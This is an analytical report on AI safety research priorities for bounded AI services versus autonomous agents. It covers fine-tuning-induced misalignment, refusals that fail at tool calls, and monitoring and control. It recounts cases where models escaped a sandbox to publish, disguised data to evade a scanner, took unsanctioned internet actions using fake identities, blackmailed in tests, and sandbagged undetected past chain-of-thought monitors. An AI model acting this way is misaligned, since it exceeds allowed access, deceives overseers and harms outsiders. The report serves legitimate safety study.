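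If p is the probability that AI arrives as bounded services, the verifier is the better choice when 10p + (1 − p) > 6p + 8(1 − p). This simplifies to p > 7/11, or about 0.64. A funder therefore only needs to judge whether p is above or below 0.64, not estimate it exactly. The threshold depends on the values assigned to each option. If the verifier were worth 4 instead of 1 in the agent case, the threshold would drop to 0.5.

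Some people will doubt that they can estimate p even roughly. Researchers who study planning call this "deep uncertainty", which includes situations where people can list the plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes one of their tools, which combines assumption-based planning with stress tests of a strategy over many possible futures. This method often compares strategies by their regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available strategy would have done. The permission system has a regret of 4 in a services world and none in an agent world, while the verifier has none in a services world and 7 in an agent world. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would choose the permission system without estimating p.

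Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine whether this way of choosing avoids probabilities. A measure of how robust an option is across many futures looks much like a probability measure, though they think this objection may be answerable. They also describe a climate-policy analysis that used both robustness and probabilities. It compared a carbon tax alone with a tax plus technology subsidies across futures drawn from 1,611 combinations of assumptions, and mapped the probabilities at which each policy did better. The threshold of 0.64 is a one-dimensional version of that map.

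### Robust work, hedges and specialisation

Robust work, such as the permission system in the example, is valuable in both worlds. A hedge is a mix of specialised projects, each valuable mainly in one world. Suppose a funder splits a budget evenly between the verifier and a monitor for long agent runs, and the monitor is worth 1 in a services world and 12 in an agent world. If half the money buys half the value, the mix is worth 5.5 in a services world and 6.5 in an agent world, which is less than the permission system in both. A stronger monitor, worth 3 and 16, would raise the mix to 6.5 and 8.5, which is more than the permission system in both.

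Hedging is harder to justify than it looks. Investors diversify because they will accept a lower average return to reduce variance, but someone whose only aim is to make a catastrophe less likely has no such reason. The expected value of an even mix is the average of its two parts, so the part with the higher expected value would do at least as well alone. The argument for a mix depends on diminishing returns, where the tenth team on one problem adds less than the first team on another. Returns may also increase at first, because research is hard to do alone and some safety methods may be of little use until they are mature. Both would favour concentrating effort.

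Krakovna argues for a portfolio of approaches because safety research is speculative, and if different groups start from different assumptions, at least some of them are more likely to be right. She would judge a line of research partly by whether it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. In 2017 she listed modular general AI as one such assumption and noted that Drexler had done most of the work on it. On this view, the field as a whole should hedge, but individual researchers can still specialise. Delaney argues similarly in *What timelines to act on* that people at leading AI companies should focus more on very early arrival dates for advanced AI and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

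A single team can do better by specialising than by doing robust work if it is confident about p, as the last column of the table shows. Specialising can also be better if it costs much less. If the verifier cost half as much as the permission system, and value rose in proportion to spending, the same money would buy 20 and 2 units instead of 10 and 1. The verifier would then be the better choice at any p above 0.3, down from 0.64. Neglect also matters, because the values should measure what one more team would add. If dozens of teams were already building permission systems, another might add only 2 and 3 units, and the verifier would be the better choice at any p above 0.2.

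### Ngo's leverage argument

Someone could accept all of this, believe services will come first, and still work mainly on agent safety. Ngo argues for this in *Comments on CAIS*, though he is less confident of it than of his other claims. He expects that people will eventually be able to build unified agents with unbounded goals. He thinks such agents would overtake a system of services because their internal structure would be more efficient and they would work harder at improving themselves. He does not think global coordination would reliably stop people from building them.

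He considers superintelligent services much less likely than superintelligent agents to cause an existential catastrophe, so research on services has less risk to reduce. For example, cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 percent risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. He concludes that research on services should not be the main focus unless it is much more tractable than other technical safety research.

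These numbers are only illustrative, and the margin between them is small. If the risk from agents were 40 percent, cutting it by a tenth would remove 4 points, less than services research would remove. Ngo also argues that agents are the bigger threat if they are ten times as dangerous as services and have more than a 10 percent chance of arriving. One reply is that the tenfold ratio assumes services are quite safe, since nothing could be ten times as dangerous as services if their risk were above 10 percent. Their risk may well be high. Narrow problem-solvers can be enough to cause harm, whereas many protective services seem to need general reasoning, so the dangerous services may arrive first.

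Research on the bigger threat is also not always the better choice. If only one of the two worlds will exist, the expected value is 5 × (1 − p) points for research on agents and 4.5 × p for research on services, so research on agents has the higher expected value only if p is below about 0.53. Ngo's argument therefore depends on his expectation that agents will come eventually. If both kinds of system will exist, the 5 and the 4.5 can be compared directly.

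One reply on tractability is that services research was far more neglected. When Ngo wrote, perhaps one person was working on Drexler's picture and tens to hundreds were working on agents, so an extra researcher might have achieved much more on services. Another reply is that people understand unlikely or unfamiliar worlds badly, so most research aimed at such worlds will be misguided, however high the stakes. This second reply is now a weaker objection to work on agents, because researchers can watch coding agents at work. It still has some force, because an agent that updates a payments library is very different from the unbounded optimiser Ngo has in mind.

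Forethought also considers how good the future would be if the catastrophe did not happen, which Ngo's comparison leaves out. It estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be about 30 to 50 percent more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027. Forethought puts little weight on the exact figures, and nobody has made the same estimate for services and agents. But 5 points is only 11 percent more than 4.5, so Ngo's result would reverse if the future were more than about 11 percent better in a services world.

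### If services come first and agents later

The most direct reply to Ngo is that if powerful services arrive before agents, people could use them to stop others from building dangerous agents or to control those agents from outside. Confining an agent, or having a strong overseer supervise it, is more likely to work when capable services can help. Forethought offers some support for this idea. It says the most viable ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones, but it expects these methods to work less well if capabilities rise quickly.

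Ngo answers that this plan needs both very capable services and very good global coordination, and he considers both unlikely. He also thinks a safe period of services would weaken the case for caution, because people would conclude that the warnings about AI had been wrong. One supporter of the plan guessed that it had about a 5 percent chance of working, but called the number completely made up. The supporter said the figure was low mostly because different worlds call for very different actions and it is uncertain which world will arrive, not because the other 95 percent of cases are hopeless.

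In this sequence both worlds occur, so the values are added rather than weighted by probability. If the invented values each covered a period of equal length, the verifier would be worth 10 + 1 = 11 and the permission system 6 + 8 = 14. The early period should count for more if a disaster involving services could do permanent damage, or if people learn something from incidents with services that they can use on agents. A verifier that prevented a serious failure would also leave more time for work on agents.

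Extra time is more useful if the field is growing. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the field's researchers and much of its money, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Ten more years at those rates would multiply the community's resources by 2.6 to 9.3. Forethought warns that postponing some of the work meant for a later period has drawbacks, so this growth may not justify working only on services now and leaving agents to a larger field. Companies are also already handing whole software projects to agents, so for that kind of work the period of autonomous agents has begun.

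## Shared foundation models and the case for model-level safety work

If the insurer's pipeline and the software-maintenance agent run on the same foundation model, making that model more honest should make both the drafted letters and the agent's progress reports more reliable. Model-level safety work is work of this kind, which studies or changes the model itself and leaves the scaffold alone. The argument that it keeps its value has two premises and a conclusion:

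1. Companies build services and agents on the same few foundation models.
2. A model's dispositions (what it tends to do) and its flaws persist through whatever scaffold surrounds it.
3. Safety work on the model therefore pays in both a services world and an agent world.

The premise about shared models fits current practice. Companies use prompts and extra training to adapt one general model to many tasks. Claude models, for example, power both Claude Code and the systems that Anthropic's customers have built for themselves. The premise would have looked much weaker in 2019, when Drexler pictured specialised systems supplying specialised services. If a translator and a claims classifier have nothing in common, fixing one does not improve the other. When services share a model, work on that model can reach many of them at once, but a flaw in it can also affect many of them.

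Whether dispositions and flaws persist through the scaffold is a question for experiments, and the results so far are mixed.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often adapt a foundation model to a service by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the job. Fine-tuning can unexpectedly change the model's behavior outside that job too. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause this behavior, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

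Its frequency depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate was 20 percent on eight questions that the original researchers selected afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6 percent on 48 questions registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. They trained each model on insecure code and on secure code, twice with different random seeds, and compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentence openings. Given an opening about being betrayed by a trusted person, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

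Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one run. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training early prevented misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the coding skill, so Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of overtraining. That conclusion is limited by their medical experiment, in which training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned and early stopping never prevented it at the same level of skill. However, bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the test's questions about harm.

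Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out test questions from the domain of the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The models' average shifts ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the results don't rule out a jump above 200 billion, but they do show sizeable shifts in much smaller models. Deception shifted most for nine of the 13 datasets. The most affected model also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its shift may be due to incompetence. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, which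 is a weakness because Schreiber and Goldstein often saw the effect in one run and not the other. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that minor properties of the training data may explain some of the reported behaviour.

Even so, a company cannot assume that fine-tuning for a narrow job has only narrow effects, even when the data does not look malicious. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on chemistry answers that people had posted to a question-and-answer site. The most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. Testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests may not reveal the misalignment, because a misaligned model can go on refusing them (*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

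The harm a misaligned model can do depends on the scaffold. A call that only returns a policy number and an amount gives the model few opportunities to cause harm, whereas the maintenance agent encounters situations that nobody planned for. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and adding instructions during training that account for the bad behaviour so that the model does not adopt it generally. After any of the three, the model could still be misaligned when some trigger appeared in its context. The scaffold matters here too, because a service with a narrow range of inputs is less likely to encounter the trigger than an agent that reads whatever it finds online.

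These experiments are also evidence against relying on the foundation model's developer alone. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 examples and 43 training steps, so a customer can undo careful safety training with modest resources.

### Traits that pass through training data

Flaws might also spread from one service to another through the data that models generate. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on them. The second copy then named cats as its favourite animal more often, although cats never appeared in its training data. If a company trained its services on another model's output, it could not detect a trait passed on this way by reading the data.

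Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest when the add-on was of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input. One Qwen model, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers under the system prompt used in training and 13 percent with no system prompt, against a baseline of 9 percent. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. OpenAI's models show it reliably, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the LoRA explanation may not apply to them.

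Changing the system prompt, which is about the smallest change anyone can make to a scaffold, nearly eliminated this trait. Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence that flaws persist from one deployment to another, though a service that keeps the same prompt in training and use would still be exposed to them.

### Mistakes that different models share

Using several models gives less protection against a flaw in one of them if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard the average was 60 percent, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give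 33 percent. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even across different companies and architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A customer who buys from two suppliers may therefore get less variety than they expect.

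Suppose the insurer has a second model extract the amount from each claim, and holds back any claim where the two amounts differ. If both models get the same 100 claims wrong, and each claim has three equally likely wrong amounts, independent errors would match about 33 times. At the rate on the smaller leaderboard, they would match 60 times. Matching errors pass the check, even if the models are not colluding. That rate comes from exam questions, and the rate for claims may be different. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so a higher rate of agreement need not mean that more errors get through. But a service that relies on differences between its components needs to measure those differences on its own task.

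### Refusals that stop at the tool call

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly in conversation. If this training carried over to tool use, a model that refused a request in chat would also refuse to carry it out with tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested this on six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 simulated interactions across fields such as medicine, finance and law. In one case, the model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it called tools to query and export clinical data it was not allowed to use. With safety instructions added to the prompt, 219 such cases remained, and they occurred in all six models. Changing the prompt's wording shifted the share of runs without forbidden tool calls by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive.

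Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often refusals in chat failed to carry over to tool use. They gave five open models 384 harmful requests, each in a chat version and a version with tools, and used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was forbidden. The models refused 44 to 76 percent of the requests in chat. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10 to 52 percent led to a forbidden call when tools were available. Command R 7B had the lowest rate but was not especially careful. It called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls broke a rule.

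The version of each request with tools also named the tools to use, and this difference in wording might account for part of the gap. However, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used identical prompts and also found substantially more violations once tools were available. Gupta and colleagues' "agents" had no memory or planning software, so access to a few tools was enough to weaken the refusals.

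In a fixed workflow, the model often produces only text, and prewritten code acts on it. If the model refuses to draft a letter, no letter goes out. An agent acts through its tool calls, so if it refuses in words but still makes the call, the action happens anyway. The usual refusal training therefore works better for many services than for agents.

### Where behaviour comes from besides the model

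These gaps would seem minor on one view of how AI systems work. On this view, agents are useful and people will build them, but the best way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict static data. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, may then add agency. On the same view, 99.9 percent of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into the static predictor, which a light adapter then turned into a chatbot. If agents are also made by lightly adapting a static model, safety researchers who study the model are studying nearly all of the system's intelligence.

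But a layer that takes little computation can still have a large effect on behaviour. In the emergent misalignment experiments, add-ons that were tiny compared with the models changed how some models behaved on almost every kind of question. The layer may also grow. The more reinforcement learning developers do on projects that last for days, the more an agent's model will differ from the one that answers single questions. Work on that model's dispositions would still be model-level work, but the argument's first premise, that services and agents share a model, would no longer hold.

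Memory causes a different problem. If the maintenance agent notes on Monday that a failing test is unimportant, it may ignore the test on Wednesday. Nobody who examined the model before deployment could have seen that note. Researchers can test the model with sample notes, but they cannot list in advance everything an agent might write to itself.

A services world might also return to small specialised models, perhaps because they are cheaper to run. Work on large foundation models would then matter less to services. In the correlated-errors study, every pair of models on the larger leaderboard shared wrong answers more often than chance predicts, which gives some reason to doubt that the small models would be fully independent. But the models in that study were all general language models. A fraud classifier trained only on the insurer's own records would probably have little in common with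 them, and making a large model more honest would not improve the classifier.

A system may be unsafe even if each of its components is safe. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences, succeeding more than 90 percent of the time. Systems can also fail without an attacker. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3 percent (0.75^20) would have got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, and good judges would have agreed to reject them. The rest were rejected everywhere because the models shared a mistake, though each firm's service might have seemed sound when examined alone.

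### Which model-level work transfers

Training against deception should transfer almost fully from bounded services to autonomous agents. It relies on none of the five bounding assumptions, because a letter that misstates why an insurer rejected a claim and a report that conceals a failing test are both wrong because they mislead the reader. The training may be more valuable for agents, since people check less of their work.

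The training material matters, though. Anthropic found that training Claude on material close to its tests of agents lowered misalignment on those tests but not on separate audits. Material that looked nothing like the tests worked better: documents about the principles Claude should follow, stories about AIs behaving well, and conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical problem. The Jerusalem Post reports Anthropic's claim that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer resort to blackmail in these tests. A later study on Anthropic's research blog simulated a wider range of deployments and found other failures, such as agents that altered records or hid a change to code. Honesty training can therefore carry over from conversations to agents, but a perfect score in one scenario is poor evidence that it has.

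Checks on the effects of fine-tuning, such as testing a model at intervals and stopping early, are also useful in both worlds. They are probably more useful in a services world, where many companies might fine-tune models for their own narrow jobs, than in an agent world with a few large developers. Measurements of shared errors lose more of their value if one integrated agent replaces the insurer's several models, though a company would still need them when choosing a second model to monitor the agent.

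Refusal training designed for single exchanges transfers only partly to tool use. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, between 48 and 90 percent of refusals carried over, counting every case without a forbidden tool call as a success. That range is probably too high for long-running agents, because each request in the tests was obviously harmful, while an agent can reach a harmful result through steps that each look reasonable. Developers could recover some of the lost safety by training models on actions as well as words. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, did this on a tool-use benchmark and found that most of the safety gain survived later training for helpfulness. The safer models were also consistently less helpful, so companies that sell agents have a reason to make them less safe than they could.

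## Monitoring and control of bounded tasks and of long-running agents

Training leaves some faults in every model, so companies also watch their AI systems at work and limit what those systems can do. Alignment, monitoring and AI control are separate parts of this effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Monitoring means observing a running system for signs of harmful or unexpected behaviour, usually so that a person or another program can step in. AI control consists of safeguards meant to work even if the model is not trustworthy.

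In the insurer's pipeline, an aligned model would write honest letters even if nobody read them. The verifier that checks each letter against the claim form is a monitor. Having ordinary code calculate the payment would be an AI control measure, because a model trying to cheat a policyholder could not change the amount. Asking the model whether it followed the rules may help with monitoring, but it is not AI control, because a dishonest model could lie.

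In engineering, "control" has an older and wider meaning that covers any way of regulating a running system. Casper and Mindermann (2026) start from that meaning in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They describe conventional monitoring as suitable for many types of AI system, whatever their scope or intelligence, and treat controlling capable systems that might undermine their overseers as a separate and harder problem.

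Developers combine these approaches. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra calls alignment the company's "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

### The monitor's job in a pipeline and in a long run

The simplest monitor filters individual outputs. For example, a chatbot company can pass each reply through a classifier that blocks unsafe text before the user sees it. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

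A filter of this kind suits the insurer because a normal letter is easy to define. It names the right policyholder, states the amount on the claim form and gives a reason that the policy allows. The monitor can check this with only the letter and the claim file. Normal behaviour is much harder to define for the software-maintenance agent. Deleting a directory or installing an unfamiliar package might be a sensible step in moving to the new payments library or a sign of trouble. To tell which, a monitor may need information about what the engineer asked for, what the agent has already tried and what it wrote in its notes two days earlier.

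Processing that context takes a lot of compute. A monitor that rereads the whole history after each of 10,000 actions reads about 50 million actions in total. Rereading it only after every hundredth action reduces the total to 505,000, but the agent can then take up to 99 actions before the next check.

Holding an action for review also disrupts the pipeline less than it disrupts the agent. The letter already waits for the claims handler's signature, and another day's delay does little harm. The agent needs the result of one command before it can choose the next, so holding a single action stops the whole job. The engineer could hold only irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, about 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, which would mean about 80 in a run of 10,000. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

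This compromise does not help if the harm comes from many small steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that each step in a long run can look acceptable even though the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. Similarly, a model in a pipeline could take 2 percent off every payment without any single letter looking wrong, but comparing a month's payments with the claim forms would reveal the pattern. Bengio and colleagues also note that users can split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, which defeats a filter that judges each answer alone. Somebody therefore has to look across cases even with bounded services. The insurer can usually do this later, because it can still pay policyholders what it owes them.

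The engineer may have much less time. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions in an hour, possibly while the engineer is asleep. The first response usually has to be automatic, such as pausing the session, and a person can then decide what to do. Even a person who is present may not be a reliable check, because people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

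### False alarms over 1,000 tasks and 10,000 actions

Suppose a monitor checks either 1,000 separate claims or every action in one long run, and nearly all of these items are harmless. It wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless items, and a person needs five minutes to clear each false alarm. The 1 percent and five-minute figures are invented.

| | 1,000 claims | One run of 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
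| False alarms | 10 | 100 |
| Time to clear them | 50 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Work that stops | 10 letters, while 990 go out | The whole project, 100 times |
| Rate needed for one false alarm on average | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 10,000 harmless actions has almost no chance (0.99^10,000) of finishing its run without a false alarm. For nine runs in ten to finish without one, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 95,000.

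Real problems are also harder to find among the agent's alarms. Suppose, again with invented rates, that one claim in 1,000 produces a harmful letter, one long run in 100 contains a single harmful action, and the monitor catches 90 percent of both. About one alarm in 12 would then be real for the claims, compared with one in 11,000 for the agent. An engineer who had dismissed thousands of false alarms would probably stop reading them carefully.

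The company could raise the threshold for an alarm, but then the monitor would miss more harmful actions. It could also have the monitor judge the run in blocks of 100 actions. That would reduce 10,000 judgements to 100, so the same 1 percent rate would produce only one false alarm per run. A block also gives the monitor more context than a single action, although the alarm may come too late to stop the first harmful step.

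In some ways this arithmetic makes monitoring agents look harder than it is. False alarms often repeat, so an engineer who has cleared one unusual command can tell the monitor to allow it for the rest of the run. Misconduct that takes many steps also gives the monitor more chances to catch it. If a harmful plan takes 20 steps and the monitor has an independent 10 percent chance of flagging each, it will flag at least one 88 percent of the time. However, the chances may not be independent, especially if the monitor runs on a model that makes the same mistakes as the agent.

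Casper and Mindermann list a low false-positive rate as a goal for research on monitoring users. OpenAI has also had to deal with false positives when monitoring its own agents. It made the first version of its monitor for long runs deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI built that monitor after an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods behaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed. The model, which had disproved the well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, was in limited internal use at the time. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

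In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only on OpenAI's internal Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit publicly on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. A fast response may therefore not be enough once information has left the company.

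In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner, which checked individual actions, blocked the first attempt. The model then disguised what it was sending, and the scanner failed to detect a second attempt with the same purpose.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and trained this model to retain them better. The new monitor follows the whole sequence of actions from the start of the run and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and may let it continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

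OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. The company then restored limited access. It had seen no serious circumvention by the time it published its account several weeks later, on 20 July 2026.

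This is encouraging evidence for monitoring whole trajectories, but it is limited. OpenAI does not report the share of misaligned actions that the monitor caught or its rate of false alarms. The replays did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, because models behave somewhat randomly and OpenAI could not rebuild every environment perfectly. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. It did no harm because it timed out before running, so its low severity was partly due to luck. OpenAI also changed the model's training and its monitoring together, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from the monitor.

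Having the user review alerts is another possible weakness, because users often want the job finished and so are not the most impartial judges of whether it should continue. A separate review team would be more independent but would know less about the task.

### The AISI incident

A week after OpenAI published its account, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a more serious failure in its own work. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, in which agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. In 10 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

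Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, included such an action. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

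The actions took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Even so, the earliest actions may have gone unnoticed for about three days. The monitoring detected the Tor traffic but not the false identities or the malicious code, so AISI might have taken longer to notice if the agent had not used Tor.

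Monitoring this exercise would have been unusually difficult because attacking computers was the assigned task. The same technique could be acceptable against the simulated network and unacceptable against a real one, so a monitor would have needed information about the target and the limits of the exercise. AISI now plans real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside those limits. It is also adding finer restrictions on internet access, which would limit the damage even when monitoring fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly called for real-time oversight after the incident and warned against relying only on detection after the fact.

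The incident does not show how often deployed agents behave this way. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber-attacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, although agents also broke the limits in runs where a permitted solution was available. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test. The delay still matters for monitoring, whatever the agents believed, because the messages went to real people.

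### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can search this text for signs of a harmful plan before the plan has any effect. Such monitoring would have been useful in OpenAI's scanner case, where the model stated in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the scanner.

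A model's written reasoning does not always explain what it did. Casper and Mindermann describe models that chose an answer because of a hint they should not have used, such as the correct option always being B, and then gave a logical argument for it. They also warn that if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. Developers who want to preserve this kind of monitoring therefore have to be careful about using its results in training.

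In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Monitorability fell across most lengths of output, according to the model card as quoted by The Stack. OpenAI tested Astra in its ordinary state and in adversarial conditions that pushed it to evade the monitors. In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

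OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags came partly from monitors that read the chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to Astra revealing less there. But Astra also did better on OpenAI's separate tests of whether the model respects its limits, so revealing less is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

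OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, reading the chain of thought may be less useful for many bounded services than for agents. A model can misreport one amount on a claim without writing much down, but it can't as easily carry out a plan that lasts for days without working through it in text.

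That advantage could disappear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything. The experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Without one, changes in model architecture could make monitors that depend on readable reasoning lose their value for both bounded services and autonomous agents.

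### Whether bounded services need AI control

Bounded services can have less need for AI control than agents do. A model that drafts an insurer's letters has little opportunity to cause harm if it has no tools or memory and a handler reads every draft. These limits already provide much of the protection that AI control is meant to provide, so the insurer might gain little by spending heavily on extra safeguards.

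But a bounded service can still run on a general model that nobody has good reason to trust. Such a model may behave well until a particular trigger appears in its input, as the experiments on fine-tuning showed. Deliberate underperformance, which Astra managed to conceal when OpenAI pushed it to, can also happen in a short run. For example, a service that reviews code for a bank gives one bounded answer at a time, but a single dishonest approval could let a serious flaw into the bank's software.

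Monitors are often bounded services themselves. For example, a model that judges whether an agent's next action is safe has a defined task and returns a short answer. Casper and Mindermann discuss a proposal called Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action breaks a safety rule and block the action if necessary. They also point out that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems doing the overseeing in such schemes. Companies that depend on these services to restrain agents need safeguards in case the services are untrustworthy.

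The reply is therefore right about services whose output has serious consequences and gets no independent check. It is weaker for the insurer's letters, where fixed code for the payment and regular human review of a sample of claims might be enough. Agents need more AI control because they have more ways to act and more time to try them, but models that don't choose their own steps can need it too.

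### What a company could keep if it moved to agents

An insurer that replaced its pipeline with an agent could keep most of its review team. The reviewers would have to learn to follow long runs, but they would still know the company's rules, which mistakes hurt policyholders and whom to call. AISI's security staff uncovered the incident through general monitoring that was not designed for watching agents.

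The incident response routine should also transfer well. AISI stopped the related evaluations, cut off internal access to its most capable models, searched for other cases and contacted the people affected. An insurer that discovered false statements in its letters would do much the same. The insurer would need to act faster with an agent, so some steps that staff now take by hand, particularly stopping the system, would have to be automated.

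Records of actions are at least as valuable for agents as for services. AISI found the full set of 19 actions by searching the transcripts of all 122 runs with automated tools and then having experts read them. OpenAI used its records to rebuild the situations in which its model had misbehaved. The insurer's existing records would not be detailed enough for this, since they need only link each letter to a claim, but the practice of keeping and searching records would still be useful for agents.

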